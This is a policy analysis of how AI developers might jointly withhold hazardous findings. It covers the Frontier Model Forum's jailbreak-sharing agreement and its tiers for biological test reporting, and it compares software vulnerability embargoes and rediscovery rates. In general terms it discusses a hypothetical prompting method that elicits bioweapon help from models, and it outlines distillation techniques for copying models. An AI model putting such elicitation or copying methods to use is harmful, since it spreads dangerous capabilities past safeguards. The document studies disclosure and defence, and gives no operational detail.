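The claim of success therefore rests on the word of an organisation with a stake in it. Member firms fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees and have representatives on its operating board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. The claim may still be true, and there are good reasons to keep the contents of a jailbreak repository private. But those reasons do not apply to a yearly count of findings and fixes, from which an attacker would learn almost nothing. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan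 a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) reported that the three firms plan to create this authority, which might eventually provide some scrutiny.

The FMF plans to pilot voluntary sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. It also intends to develop tools and other resources that would help the wider field but are too sensitive to publish, which might include a set of dangerous biology questions for testing models. A small developer with no biologists could use the questions to check whether its model gives dangerous answers, but publishing them would show everyone what to ask.

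The expansion resembles Microsoft's decision to place its data on AI-designed toxins with a non-profit that vets each request. It would help defenders the current channel doesn't reach, but each new recipient is another possible source of a leak, and a young company may have weaker security than Google or Microsoft. The FMF was still working on the expansion in May 2026.

### What developers would publish about biological tests

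The FMF published its brief on reporting tiers for biological safety tests ten days before it announced the agreement. The brief's recommendations are preliminary and draw on expert discussions and the thinking of member firms. Its general rule is that a developer should share information more widely only when it is highly confident that doing so will not create a hazard.

| Tier | What the brief places there | Main exceptions |
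|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question, area of biology, type of test, participants' expertise, models tested, sample tasks, overall results, limitations | Model names, sample tasks, methods of analysis and overall results may need more protection if the results are dangerous |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, trusted researchers and other developers | Detailed threat scenarios, full test methods, detailed interpretation of results, elicitation methods | Scenarios for the most severe threats stay mostly private |
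| Private | Specific vulnerabilities, specific training data, private datasets | Vulnerabilities may go further after a fix or a set period; developers may share some test datasets through networks such as the FMF |

If a firm discovered the prompting method during a trial with human volunteers, it could publish the purpose of the trial, how much biology the volunteers knew, and an overall risk rating before and after safeguards. It could also include a sample question with the name of the virus removed. It would share the prompts themselves only within trusted networks.

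Several items in the public tier depend on what the test finds. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, since there is less to hide and outsiders need to check the claim. When a model does cross a danger threshold, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little beyond the level of risk. That seems sensible for any single report, but over a series of reports, readers may notice when a firm that normally publishes pages of results publishes only a paragraph, and infer that its model crossed a threshold.

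The brief's advice on naming tested models is inconsistent. It recommends naming a model that is already publicly available, partly so that outside security experts can help fix it, but withholding the name if the results reveal an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A public model can have such a weakness, and the brief does not make clear which recommendation a firm should follow in that case.

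The brief also seems to conflict with the agreement. It says developers should not share specific vulnerabilities even within trusted networks, yet vulnerabilities are the first category of information the firms agreed to exchange. The likely explanation is that the brief allows private disclosure to anyone "for whom the information is decision relevant", which would include all six firms when an attack works on all their models. If a flaw affects only one firm's model, the brief would let rivals receive a general warning that identifies neither the model nor the method.

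If that reading is right, a developer that finds a weakness has to work out which of its rivals share it before it knows whom to tell. It can often check a text-based attack by trying it on their public services. Checking would be harder for a method that requires extra training or access to a model's parameters.

On its *AI-Bio Workstream* page, the Frontier Model Forum promises that experts will review anything it writes on AI and biological threats before publication.

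### Terms that remain unknown

The public documents mention no duty to share a finding, no duty on the finder to stay silent and no penalty for breaking the rules. The agreement itself is private, so it may contain such terms.

The available evidence hints that sharing is optional. The FMF calls the agreement voluntary and says it "enables" firms to share. Its May 2026 brief contrasts information sharing with incident reporting, where the law usually requires a firm to notify an authority. In slides for a workshop that month at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the FMF noted that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting. But "voluntary" might mean only that firms were free to sign, and the agreement could still require members to report, say, an attack that affects everyone.

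Without such a requirement, either firm with the prompting method could withhold it and leave its rivals undefended. It might do so because sharing the method would reveal how poorly it tested its last model, or because it would rather fix its own products first.

A firm that receives a finding through the Forum may have to keep it confidential, while a firm that made the same discovery itself may not. Confidentiality agreements commonly exempt information that the recipient already had or later develops independently. If the Forum's agreement does so, and one finder submits the prompting method, the other would remain free to publish it. So would any firm that could show it had reached the same result on its own. The exemption makes sense in ordinary business, because a company should not lose the use of its own work when a rival mentions the same idea. It would be a serious gap in joint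 withholding, however, because rival laboratories are quite likely to make the same discoveries.

Penalties are the least clear part of the agreement. The FMF has not said publicly whether it provides for any, or who would decide that a firm had broken the rules. The limits on how recipients may use information suggest that they accepted some kind of obligation, and a firm that broke it might face a claim under ordinary contract law. But the injured firm would have to discover the breach and prove it, perhaps by describing the hazardous finding to a court. The members could also stop sharing with the offender or expel it.

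The exchange has no known penalties, so firms probably take part because they want to keep learning what the others know. The FMF writes that sharing depends heavily on trust, and that its value "erodes quickly" if firms fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. It therefore advises against requiring firms to report a problem to a regulator because they told other firms about it.

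Firms will probably be franker with each other if a conversation cannot lead to a fine. But six firms could then learn about a danger, deal with it only partly, and leave governments unaware of it. This matters less if another law already requires them to report the danger.

### Who is outside the channel

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists the same six members as in 2024. The Forum looks for firms that can develop and deploy frontier models at scale, have a proven commitment to safety and security, and are willing to contribute to its mission. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that neither SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, nor any startup or smaller company is a member. France's Mistral and all the Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, are also outside the Forum.

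Governments are not part of the exchange so far, though the FMF is exploring ways to include them. Its director, Meserole, told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) that many frontier developers have their own voluntary arrangements with the US government, including with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. A government might therefore hear of the prompting method from one firm without learning that five others know about it.

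If the method also works on Grok or on DeepSeek's models, those companies will get no warning under the current agreement. A warning would help SpaceXAI protect its service, but it would help a developer of open-weight models mainly with its next release. Outsiders who find the method independently are also free to publish it.

The membership criteria may make this problem worse. Requiring a commitment to safety probably helps members trust one another, but it also means the firms least inclined to withhold a finding are the least likely to join. A pilot with non-members could include SpaceXAI fairly easily, but Chinese developers would be much harder to include because the American firms regard some of them as a threat to their own models.

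### Two accounts of cooperation against distillation

The main complaint concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models, but the American firms object when others do it covertly and against their terms of service. Distillation can also spread hazardous capabilities, since the new model may acquire the original's skills without its safeguards.

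The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the common techniques for copying a model's abilities. A copier might get the model to reveal its step-by-step reasoning, correct samples of reasoning, or explain in detail how it grades answers, or might just collect large numbers of responses. The usual targets include scientific reasoning and the ability to write and run code. All these techniques also have innocent uses, which makes copying hard to detect. The Forum published this analysis openly and proposed no joint countermeasures.

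In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect distillation attempts. Two months later, Meserole described more limited cooperation to a US House subcommittee. According to the transcript in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026), Meserole said that antitrust law had made the FMF cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. Asked about countering it, Meserole said, "We have not had a conversation".

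The two accounts are compatible, because firms can cooperate on detecting copying without discussing how to respond to it. Bloomberg reported cooperation on detection, although its headline described the firms as uniting to "combat" copying. Meserole's answer implies that the firms had discussed detection, though carefully, and rules out only a discussion of how to respond.

Just Security lists information that would help with detection, including details of suspicious accounts, where their traffic comes from, patterns of behaviour, and hashed prompts. Hashing turns a prompt into a code, so two firms can check whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the text. The firms could also act together, for instance by all blocking the same customer or agreeing to limit access to their new models for a time. Such agreements are more likely to raise antitrust objections than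 sharing information is.

The accounts still differ in tone. Bloomberg's sources described companies already working together, whereas Meserole described an organisation reluctant to discuss the subject. Meserole was speaking for the FMF under oath, so that account deserves more weight on what happened there. The firms probably did share some information useful for detection, but less than the headline suggests. Just Security goes further, stating that American companies are not collaborating to stop distillation. Its authors had contributed to a bill that would protect such cooperation from antitrust claims, so they had a reason to emphasise the lack of it, but Meserole's testimony supports them on joint countermeasures.

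A firm can still act alone. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, told the same hearing that in January Google had disrupted a network of proxies, computers that hide where internet traffic comes from. She said more than 500 threat actors had been using it for purposes that included distillation.

A firm that restricts access to a dangerous capability achieves less if its rivals do not do the same. According to Just Security, if several companies have comparable models, a copier may need access to only one of them. Suppose that five of the six firms limit a new generation of models to trusted partners because the models are good at finding software flaws. If the sixth sells a similar model to the public, a Chinese laboratory can distil that one, and the other five firms' restrictions achieve little. Meserole told the subcommittee that the gap between leading American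 and foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to about 4–6 months, and linked this partly to distillation.

Legal worries aside, cooperation against distillation should be relatively easy to arrange, because copying costs all the firms money and a firm that reports an attempt looks like a victim. Reporting a flaw in its own model, however, may make a firm look careless and help its competitors. The distillation exchange is therefore only weak evidence that the firms would tell each other about a finding like the prompting method.

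## How competing software companies keep flaws secret until they are fixed

Competing software companies often work together to keep flaws in their own products secret while they fix them, then publish the findings. Usually no law requires this. Security specialists call the practice coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and it is the closest working example of rivals jointly withholding dangerous findings.

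### From discovery to publication

Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately, either to the vendor (the company or project that makes the product) or to a coordinator. One long-standing coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has US government funding but depends on vendors' cooperation. The vendor confirms that the flaw is real, judges how serious it is, and starts working on a fix. The finder and the vendor agree on a date for disclosure and keep the flaw secret until then. On that date, the vendor releases its patch and the finder publishes the details.

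CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the finder of a flaw as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one". This is usually easy when only one vendor is involved. Art Manion, who then managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told a US Senate committee that single-vendor cases were "largely a solved problem" but that cases with many vendors remained unsolved (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018).

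When many vendors are involved, CERT/CC usually tells the makers of the faulty component first and then the companies that build on it. In rare cases, coordinators also warn large service providers and operators of critical infrastructure. Sometimes one vendor writes a fix and the others only have to pass it on. In other cases, every vendor has to write its own, and those that finish early wait for the rest. An attack that works on all six AI firms' models would likewise require each firm to write its own fix.

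Vendors whose products share a flaw aim to release their patches simultaneously because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw. If one company releases its patch a month early, it protects its own customers but puts its rivals' customers in more danger.

*Embargoed hardware issues*, a page in the Linux kernel's documentation, describes how rivals can work on a fix without revealing it. Many developers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, work for competing companies. For each hardware flaw, a small security team sets up an encrypted mailing list and asks the company reporting the flaw to list everyone who already knows about it. Developers write and review patches in a private repository, and they may not use their employers' shared machines to build or test them. The parties then negotiate a time to release the fix to everyone else simultaneously. The team objects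 to extending an embargo to match the date of a conference talk.

### Three embargoes and how they ended

| Flaw | Who knew | Secret from | Planned end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS | A long list of vendors, including Microsoft and Cisco | By March 2008 | Patches on 8 July, details in early August | Patches on time, details out on 21 July |
| Meltdown and Spectre | At least seven large companies and some of Intel's customers | June 2017 | 9 January 2018 | Published on 3 January |
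| KRACK | At least 28 vendors | July 2017 | End of August, later 16 October | OpenBSD patched on 30 August, publication on 16 October |

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to plant false addresses in it. According to Faber (2008), CERT/CC's first contact was on 19 March and a summit at Microsoft took place on 31 March. The vendors released patches together on 8 July, and Kaminsky announced the flaw that day but withheld the details. He planned to explain the attack at a conference a month later, to give network operators time to install the patches first.

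They got 13 days before Halvar Flake, an expert in taking software apart to learn how it works, posted a guess about the flaw. A few hours later, a researcher at Matasano Security who knew the details confirmed the guess, according to TechNewsWorld's *Researcher Spills Beans on DNS Flaw Specs*. Matasano removed its post and apologised. The company said that someone had written the post in advance for the day the details came out, and that it went up by accident, according to Linux Journal's *Details of DNS Glitch Slip into the Wild*.

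The DNS flaw stayed secret for more than three months while vendors wrote the patches, although Schneier, in *The DNS Vulnerability*, thought too many people knew about it for the secret to last. Everyone else learned from the announcement of 8 July that there was something to look for. Kaminsky had asked researchers not to speculate in public, but they largely ignored the request (Edge 2008). Google's announcement of its quantum attack seems to have attracted competitors in much the same way.

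Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in processor design that let one program read memory belonging to another, including passwords and encryption keys. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, notified the affected vendors in June 2017. It normally allows 90 days for a fix, but extended the deadline to 9 January 2018 because this fix was so complex. Intel (2018) told Congress in a letter that it informed computer makers and cloud providers only once fixes were far enough along, and that they had to agree to confidentiality until the same date. Secrecy therefore depended on some companies' signed agreements as well as on goodwill.

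SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* lists seven companies that later answered questions from Congress: Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Several compete directly in chips, operating systems or cloud computing. They kept the Meltdown and Spectre flaws secret for at least six months, though clues began to appear in November. Linux developers were applying patches in public, and an observer quoted in Willison (2018) recognised "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline". Google disclosed the flaws on 3 January because of public reports and growing speculation, according to its post *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018).

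The work of fixing the flaw revealed it, so the embargo failed without anyone in the group breaking it. Manion still considered the process reasonably successful, because rivals had cooperated and large providers had protected many users by the time of publication. But Manion also thought the companies had been too secretive. Many defenders were taken by surprise, and some patches caused new problems. One early Microsoft update for Windows 7 mistakenly let any user take complete control of the computer.

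The companies also left out most of the US government. CERT/CC and US-CERT, the government's response team, both learned of the flaws on the day Google published them. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers slam private sector for Meltdown and Spectre secrecy* quotes a senator as saying that only IBM, of the 12 companies the Senate asked, had contacted the government beforehand. Intel had planned to brief governments before 9 January. Microsoft had a programme that warned some governments five days before a disclosure, but Meltdown and Spectre came out six days early. If AI firms wait until the last week to tell a government about a hazardous finding, it could likewise become public first.

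KRACK was a set of weaknesses in WPA2, the standard that protected nearly all modern Wi-Fi networks. Mathy Vanhoef, who discovered it, began notifying vendors in mid-July 2017. He then realised that the fault lay in the standard itself and brought in CERT/CC, which sent a broad notice on 28 August. CERT/CC's *Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA) handshake traffic can be manipulated* (2017) lists at least 28 affected vendors that were notified in advance, including Apple, Google, Cisco and Intel. KRACK became public on 16 October.

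OpenBSD, a volunteer-built operating system known for its attention to security, patched the flaw on 30 August. Its leader, Theo de Raadt, had complained that holding back a finished fix for a month was discouraging, and Vanhoef had agreed to let the project patch silently. Vanhoef later called this a bad decision because others could have found the flaw by studying the patch. He said OpenBSD would in future hear about flaws closer to the end of an embargo.

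The OpenBSD developer Stefan Sperling gives a somewhat different account, reproduced in isopenbsdsecu.re's *Embargoes handling*. He says that the original embargo ran to the end of August, and that when CERT/CC's involvement delayed publication, OpenBSD kept to the original date with Vanhoef's agreement. One reason he gives for not waiting is that secrecy left users exposed to any insider who chose to exploit the flaw, and OpenBSD did not know who the other insiders were.

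On both accounts, OpenBSD had permission to act early, so it did not break the embargo. It thought a long embargo did more harm than good, and it wanted to act sooner than the other parties did. This is close to the timing version of the unilateralist's curse, except that the discoverer could have refused permission.

### The rules of the linux-distros list

Most embargoes get less attention than these. Many pass through linux-distros, a private mailing list for the security teams of Linux distributions, which are complete operating systems built around the Linux kernel. Some distributions are commercial rivals. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out the rules:

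- The longest embargo is 14 days, and the list's managers prefer less than seven.
- Whoever reports a flaw has to propose a publication date at the start, and has to publish enough detail afterwards for outsiders to fix it too.
- Members may share the information only with colleagues who need it to prepare the fix, and may not so much as hint at it elsewhere.
- Members may not ship an undocumented fix early, which rules out what OpenBSD did with KRACK.

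Anyone who reports a kernel flaw must first notify the kernel's own security team and wait for a fix. Most of the slow work should therefore be over by the time rival distributions hear of the flaw, which is partly why two weeks can be enough.

To join, a distribution needs users outside its own organisation, a public record, at least a year long, of releasing security fixes within 10 days, and someone trusted to vouch for it. These conditions keep out anyone who would learn about flaws early but do little with the information.

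A member that leaks must immediately tell the reporter and the list how far the information has gone. It must then investigate and explain how it will prevent another leak. The published rules do not mention expulsion or any other punishment. The kernel's hardware security team is much stricter. It immediately removes anyone who breaks its pledge of confidentiality from the current case and the related mailing lists, and excludes them from future cases. The team cannot sign confidentiality agreements because it is not a formal body, so it relies on exclusion, which it calls "a highly effective deterrent".

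Employees can leak a flaw even when their company has not decided to cheat. A coordinator of embargoes for one open-source project wrote on the oss-sec mailing list that the project's premature disclosures had come from developers who felt pressured to tell their managers or their employer's security group. An AI researcher who receives a rival's finding in confidence might feel the same pressure.

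The rules cannot stop people outside the list from publishing a flaw. In spring 2026 Hyunwoo Kim found Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws that let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it. The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug* reports that Kim told the kernel's maintainers about them on 30 April. Kim brought them to linux-distros on 7 May, with a five-day embargo. By the end of that day an outsider had published a working attack, and Kim released everything before full patches were ready.

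In a message archived by Openwall (2026), the outsider says that a related fix had already appeared in the public Linux code, and that another researcher had publicly remarked that it resembled a recent serious flaw. The outsider reports reading the fix and building an attack from it without knowing of any embargo. The list's rules generally treat a flaw as public once its fix is public. According to the timeline quoted in *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*, the parties had already agreed that Kim would publish if a third party did so first.

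### Shorter embargoes since AI

AI has made it much easier to find a flaw by working backwards from its patch. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains why this undermines Project Zero's "90 + 30" policy, which gave vendors 90 days to write a fix and users another 30 to install it before the details came out. Attackers can now turn a patch into an attack so fast that Silvanovich treats the delay as roughly zero. Withholding the details for 30 days after a patch therefore protects hardly anyone, and may lead users to believe wrongly that the flaw is still secret.

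Google's Project Zero is cutting its disclosure deadline to 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). Anthropic announced a cut from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest (Anthropic, 2026, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*). *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) links Anthropic's change to the increased chance that someone else will find the same flaw.

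A deadline also makes slow vendors work faster, but difficult fixes still take time. Meltdown and Spectre took more than six months to fix, and some of the patches were still faulty. If a similar flaw were found in 2028, a 30-day limit would force the companies to either make an exception or publish the flaw without a fix.

### Exclusion as a private penalty

Excluding a vendor from future notices is an attractive penalty because it doesn't require going to court. Those who know of the next flaw simply don't tell the vendor, which then has to write its patch after attackers have learned of the flaw. Something like this happened to OpenBSD in June 2014, when other systems had patches ready for flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and OpenBSD did not. De Raadt had to ask users to wait a few hours.

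There is little evidence that exclusion deters leaks. The kernel team vouches for its own rule but gives no figures. Manion knew of only "a few leaks" by organisations that CERT/CC had privately notified, over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. Fear of exclusion may not be why leaks were so rare, because most vendors also want time to protect their customers, which is a good reason to keep quiet even if nobody would punish a leak.

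Some vendors care so little about early notice that threatening to exclude them would achieve nothing. A month before the OpenSSL episode, de Raadt had declined to join a private mailing list because OpenBSD's developers were unpaid and had no time for one. The makers of grsecurity, a set of security additions to Linux, refuse on principle to take part in embargoes, arguing that embargoes hide how quickly each vendor responds.

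Developers left out of an embargo also have no duty to keep the flaw secret. Intel planned to disclose Lazy FP, another processor flaw, on 27 June 2018. The Register's *Intel chip flaw* (2018) reports that Intel had declined to work with OpenBSD and DragonflyBSD under embargo. Both projects published their own patches, and Intel had to disclose the flaw two weeks early. OpenBSD said it had found the flaw independently, but Colin Percival, a former security officer of the rival system FreeBSD, said that someone had leaked it to OpenBSD's founder, Theo de Raadt. After hearing de Raadt discuss the flaw at a conference, Percival wrote a working attack in a couple of hours.

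Notifying a vendor late is often the better penalty. Vanhoef chose this for OpenBSD, and Manion describes delaying notice to vendors whose policies don't allow long embargoes. The vendor still gets some time to prepare but has fewer days in which to leak the flaw. The penalty works only if the vendor doesn't hear about the flaw from someone else first.

Excluding an AI firm from warnings would endanger outsiders more than excluding a software vendor usually does. When OpenBSD misses a warning, its users bear most of the risk. If five of the six firms punished the sixth by not telling it about the prompting method for biological weapons, its model would stay open to the method, and the victims of an attack could be anywhere. The five would therefore be reluctant to carry out a threat of exclusion in the cases that matter most. They could more credibly threaten to withhold less important findings,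 such as a collection of ordinary jailbreaks.

### Would an embargo work for AI findings?

A shared jailbreak suits an embargo fairly well, because each firm can change its own model or filters. This is easier than patching software in one way: a firm that runs its model as an online service makes the change once for every customer. It therefore avoids a delay like the month in which details of Kaminsky's DNS flaw leaked while operators were installing patches. Outsiders also can't read the change line by line, although they can probe the service and notice that it now refuses something it used to answer.

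Open-weight models are the exception, since nobody can recall the copies. Before starting an embargo, firms would have to agree whether to end it once the online services are safe or continue it because those copies are still unsafe.

Embargoes are much harder to apply to a method for eliciting a weapons capability. An embargo can reasonably end with a partial remedy, such as a filter. The one on Meltdown and Spectre ended that way, since only new processors could fully solve most of the problem. But if the method works on models that anyone can download, publishing it may never become acceptable. The firms would have to keep extending the embargo, which software companies have little experience of doing.

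A secret is also more likely to leak the longer firms have to keep it. Suppose each of six firms independently has a 1% chance of leaking a secret in any given week. The secret has an 89% chance of lasting two weeks, the longest embargo that linux-distros allows, and a 4% chance of lasting a year. The 1% is invented, and firms careful enough to keep the secret for the first few months may well stay careful. Still, a good record with short embargoes is weak evidence that the same companies could keep a secret for years.

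AI firms deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation worthwhile. Six companies that test similar models will keep finding things the others need to know, and they can already share those findings through the Frontier Model Forum. A group this small may also find it easier to trace a leak than the dozens of vendors in the KRACK case would have.

Credit is a more awkward problem. Researchers under an embargo postpone recognition, but they receive it once the flaw is made public. Kaminsky explained the DNS flaw to a packed hall, and Vanhoef presented KRACK as an academic paper. On linux-distros, publication is compulsory. Someone who discovers an elicitation method that must stay secret permanently gets no such recognition, and has a growing reason to publish as colleagues build reputations on work they can discuss. A sealed, dated record could prove who was first if the method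 ever came out, but until then it would not help the discoverer much in applying for jobs.

The disclosure policies that AI companies announced in 2026 deal mainly with flaws their models find in other people's software. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports, for example, that OpenAI's five-stage plan lets the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on biological tests includes time limits on vulnerability details, which come closer to an embargo for AI models, but six firms whose models shared a vulnerability would also have to agree on who sets the disclosure date and what happens if one of them isn't ready.

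The firms could borrow Kim's agreement about what to do if an outsider publishes first, but would need to change it. Once an attack on Linux is public, releasing the full details helps thousands of administrators protect their machines. But if an outsider published a rough version of the prompting method, releasing the firms' own, more effective prompts would mostly help attackers. The firms should instead quickly tell other developers and governments how to detect the method.

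## How long a finding stays unknown when one developer withholds it

How soon others rediscover a finding that one developer withholds depends on how many people are looking and how quickly they find things.

### A simple model of rediscovery

Suppose that N other firms work on similar models and that each rediscovers the finding at an average rate of λ (lambda) a year. If the firms work independently and the rate never changes, the chance that none of them has found it by time t is

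e^(−Nλt).

In the six-firm case, one firm has the prompting method and five rivals don't, so N is 5. If λ is 0.2 a year, each rival has about an 18% chance of finding the method in a given year. The chance that all five still lack it is 61% after six months and 37% after a year. On average, the first rediscovery comes after 1/(Nλ), or one year. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured λ for AI laboratories.

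A rival that finds the method may also withhold it. In the earlier example, 16% misjudged a moderately harmful finding. If only that share of finders publish, the expected time to publication rises from one year to about six, assuming a steady supply of new finders. If the five rivals are the only possible finders and each decides once, there is a 42% chance that none of them ever publishes.

The first firm therefore learns little from the absence of a publication about whether it alone has the method. After a year in this example, there is an 85% chance that nobody has published the method, but only a 37% chance that no rival has found it. If nobody has published it, the chance that at least one rival has it is still about 57%.

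The assumption of independence can fail in two ways. First, rivals that read the same papers and use the same tools may make discoveries together. If all five always found things at the same moment, they would count as a single searcher, and the chance of no rediscovery within a year would rise to 82%. Second, the first firm read those papers too, and its success suggests that the finding had recently become easy to make, which raises λ for every rival. This second effect is probably larger for AI findings, since discoveries often follow a new model or technique that every laboratory gets at about the same time.

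Findings also differ in difficulty. Suppose that λ is 0.02 for half of them and 0.38 for the other half, keeping the average at 0.2. After five years, 30% of the findings would remain unknown, compared with less than 1% if all were equally hard. Nearly all of those still unknown would be difficult ones. A finding that has already stayed secret for two years is therefore more likely to stay unknown for another year than one that a firm discovered last week.

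### Rediscovery of software flaws before AI

The best data come from software security. Two 2017 studies reached quite different estimates of how often someone else finds a flaw.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined 207 exploits (working attack programs) that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. The exploits relied on zero-day flaws, for which no public fix exists. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock of such flaws within a year. For the 127 exploits with suitable records, the average life was 6.9 years and the median about five. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. A curve with a constant rate of discovery, like the model above, fitted these lifetimes reasonably well.

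The two figures are hard to reconcile, because an average life of 6.9 years implies that about 13% of flaws become known in the first year, more than twice the 5.7% figure. The gap may exist partly because the lifetime estimate left out "immortal" exploits, which target products that nobody will ever patch. It seems safer to treat 5.7% as the low end of what the data support.

Nine of the exploits used flaws that the group had bought from outside researchers, so at least one other person knew about each from the start. Two of the nine stopped working when developers rewrote the code, and the other seven became public or were patched after an average of 521 days. The sample is small, but the result fits the expectation that a secret lasts less time when more people know it.

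*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 mostly severe flaws in open-source software. It counted 12.7% of them as rediscovered, meaning that a separate party also reported the flaw before the fix came out.

| Flaws | What counts as rediscovery | Share rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Private group's exploits (Ablon and Bogart) | An outsider finds and discloses the flaw | 5.7% within a year |
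| Chrome (Herr and colleagues) | A second party reports it before the fix | 10.8% |
| Firefox (Herr and colleagues) | Same | 14.0% |
| Android (Herr and colleagues) | Same | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (Herr and colleagues) | Same | 3.5%, from only 57 flaws |

The paper's first version gave higher figures for Chrome and Firefox. After checking the records by hand, Herr and colleagues removed supposed rediscoveries in Chrome that were repeat reports from Google's own automated testing system.

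Much of the difference between the studies comes from the kind of flaw. The private group's specialists chose flaws that would support a working attack, which were probably harder to find than the average serious bug. The browser and Android flaws included any severe flaw that anyone reported, and the companies paid outsiders to look for them, so more people were searching. Whether the software was open source seems to matter less. Most of the private group's exploits targeted closed-source products, but Ablon and Bogart found almost the same life expectancy for flaws in open and closed source software.

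The studies also measured different events. Ablon and Bogart counted a private flaw as found when it became public, so an intelligence service that found the same flaw and said nothing would not appear in their figures. Herr and colleagues counted second reports to the vendor, which stop once a patch is out because there is little reason to report a fixed flaw. Both studies therefore miss people who find a flaw and keep it for themselves, the finders who matter most to someone worried about attackers.

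More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Patches explain some of that, because rediscoveries are no longer counted once a flaw is patched. But a mixture of easy and difficult flaws would also produce this pattern, since other people find the easy ones almost immediately and the difficult ones can go years without being rediscovered.

The dispute mattered in practice because the US government keeps some flaws secret for spying instead of reporting them. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, even officials reviewing them in good faith would seldom vote to disclose one.

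A jailbreak is more like the browser flaws, since thousands of people can look for one and get credit for finding it. A training method that takes a large computing cluster to discover is closer to the private group's exploits. The model assumes a 63% chance that some rival finds the method within a year. Neither study supports a rate that high, which would have been pessimistic for software in 2017.

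### Has AI made rediscovery faster?

Linux kernel maintainers now tell people who find a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, because such bugs surface "simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day," according to the kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page. They still ask people not to post the code that triggers the bug. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, had proposed a similar rule in a May 2026 exchange with Tarreau (2026), another kernel developer. Tom's Hardware quotes Torvalds as writing that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret".

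In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a security mailing list discussion, Greg KH (2026) reported that different groups were sending the kernel team the same bug within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated in the same discussion that people report "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs more than once.

ROI AI (2026), a company that finds bugs with AI, disagreed. It had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. A dozen reports is too few to show much, and the company benefits if its findings are seen as original. The company also argued that duplicates are useful, because a bug that several people find should be fixed early.

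None of this is a measured rate. Samba's one-third share of duplicates is well above the 12.7% of 2017, but Samba may always have had many duplicates. Even before current AI tools, the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that people had rediscovered 17% of its most severe bugs and 26–28% of those in the next two tiers. The kernel's same-day duplicates are harder to explain without AI. Two people who ask the same model to check the same file will often get the same answer, so their discoveries are not independent.

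The number of searchers and the speed of each search both appear to be rising. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that newly catalogued flaws were running 46% above the original forecast for the year, partly because of AI-assisted discovery. The consequences of a second discovery depend heavily on who makes it. A participant in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* said that a well-meaning second finder files a duplicate report, while a malicious one attacks during the embargo.

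So far, few AI-found flaws have led to known attacks. According to Joos (2026), the security company VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026 and could confirm attacks on 14 of them. That is 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. In its report, quoted by The Next Web, VulnCheck called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

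These counts cannot include attacks that nobody has noticed. About 23% of the flaws exploited in that half-year were attacked on or before the day they were disclosed, so some attackers find or learn of flaws while they are still secret.

Rediscovery has probably become much faster for flaws that a widely available model can find on request. There is little evidence of a change for findings that still require unusual expertise or an unreleased model.

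### GPT-2 and its replicas

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known early case of an AI developer withholding something because it might be dangerous. In February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and published a paper about it, but released only a version with about 124 million parameters. It held back the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations cheaply. It then released larger versions in stages and gave research partners early access so they could study misuse.

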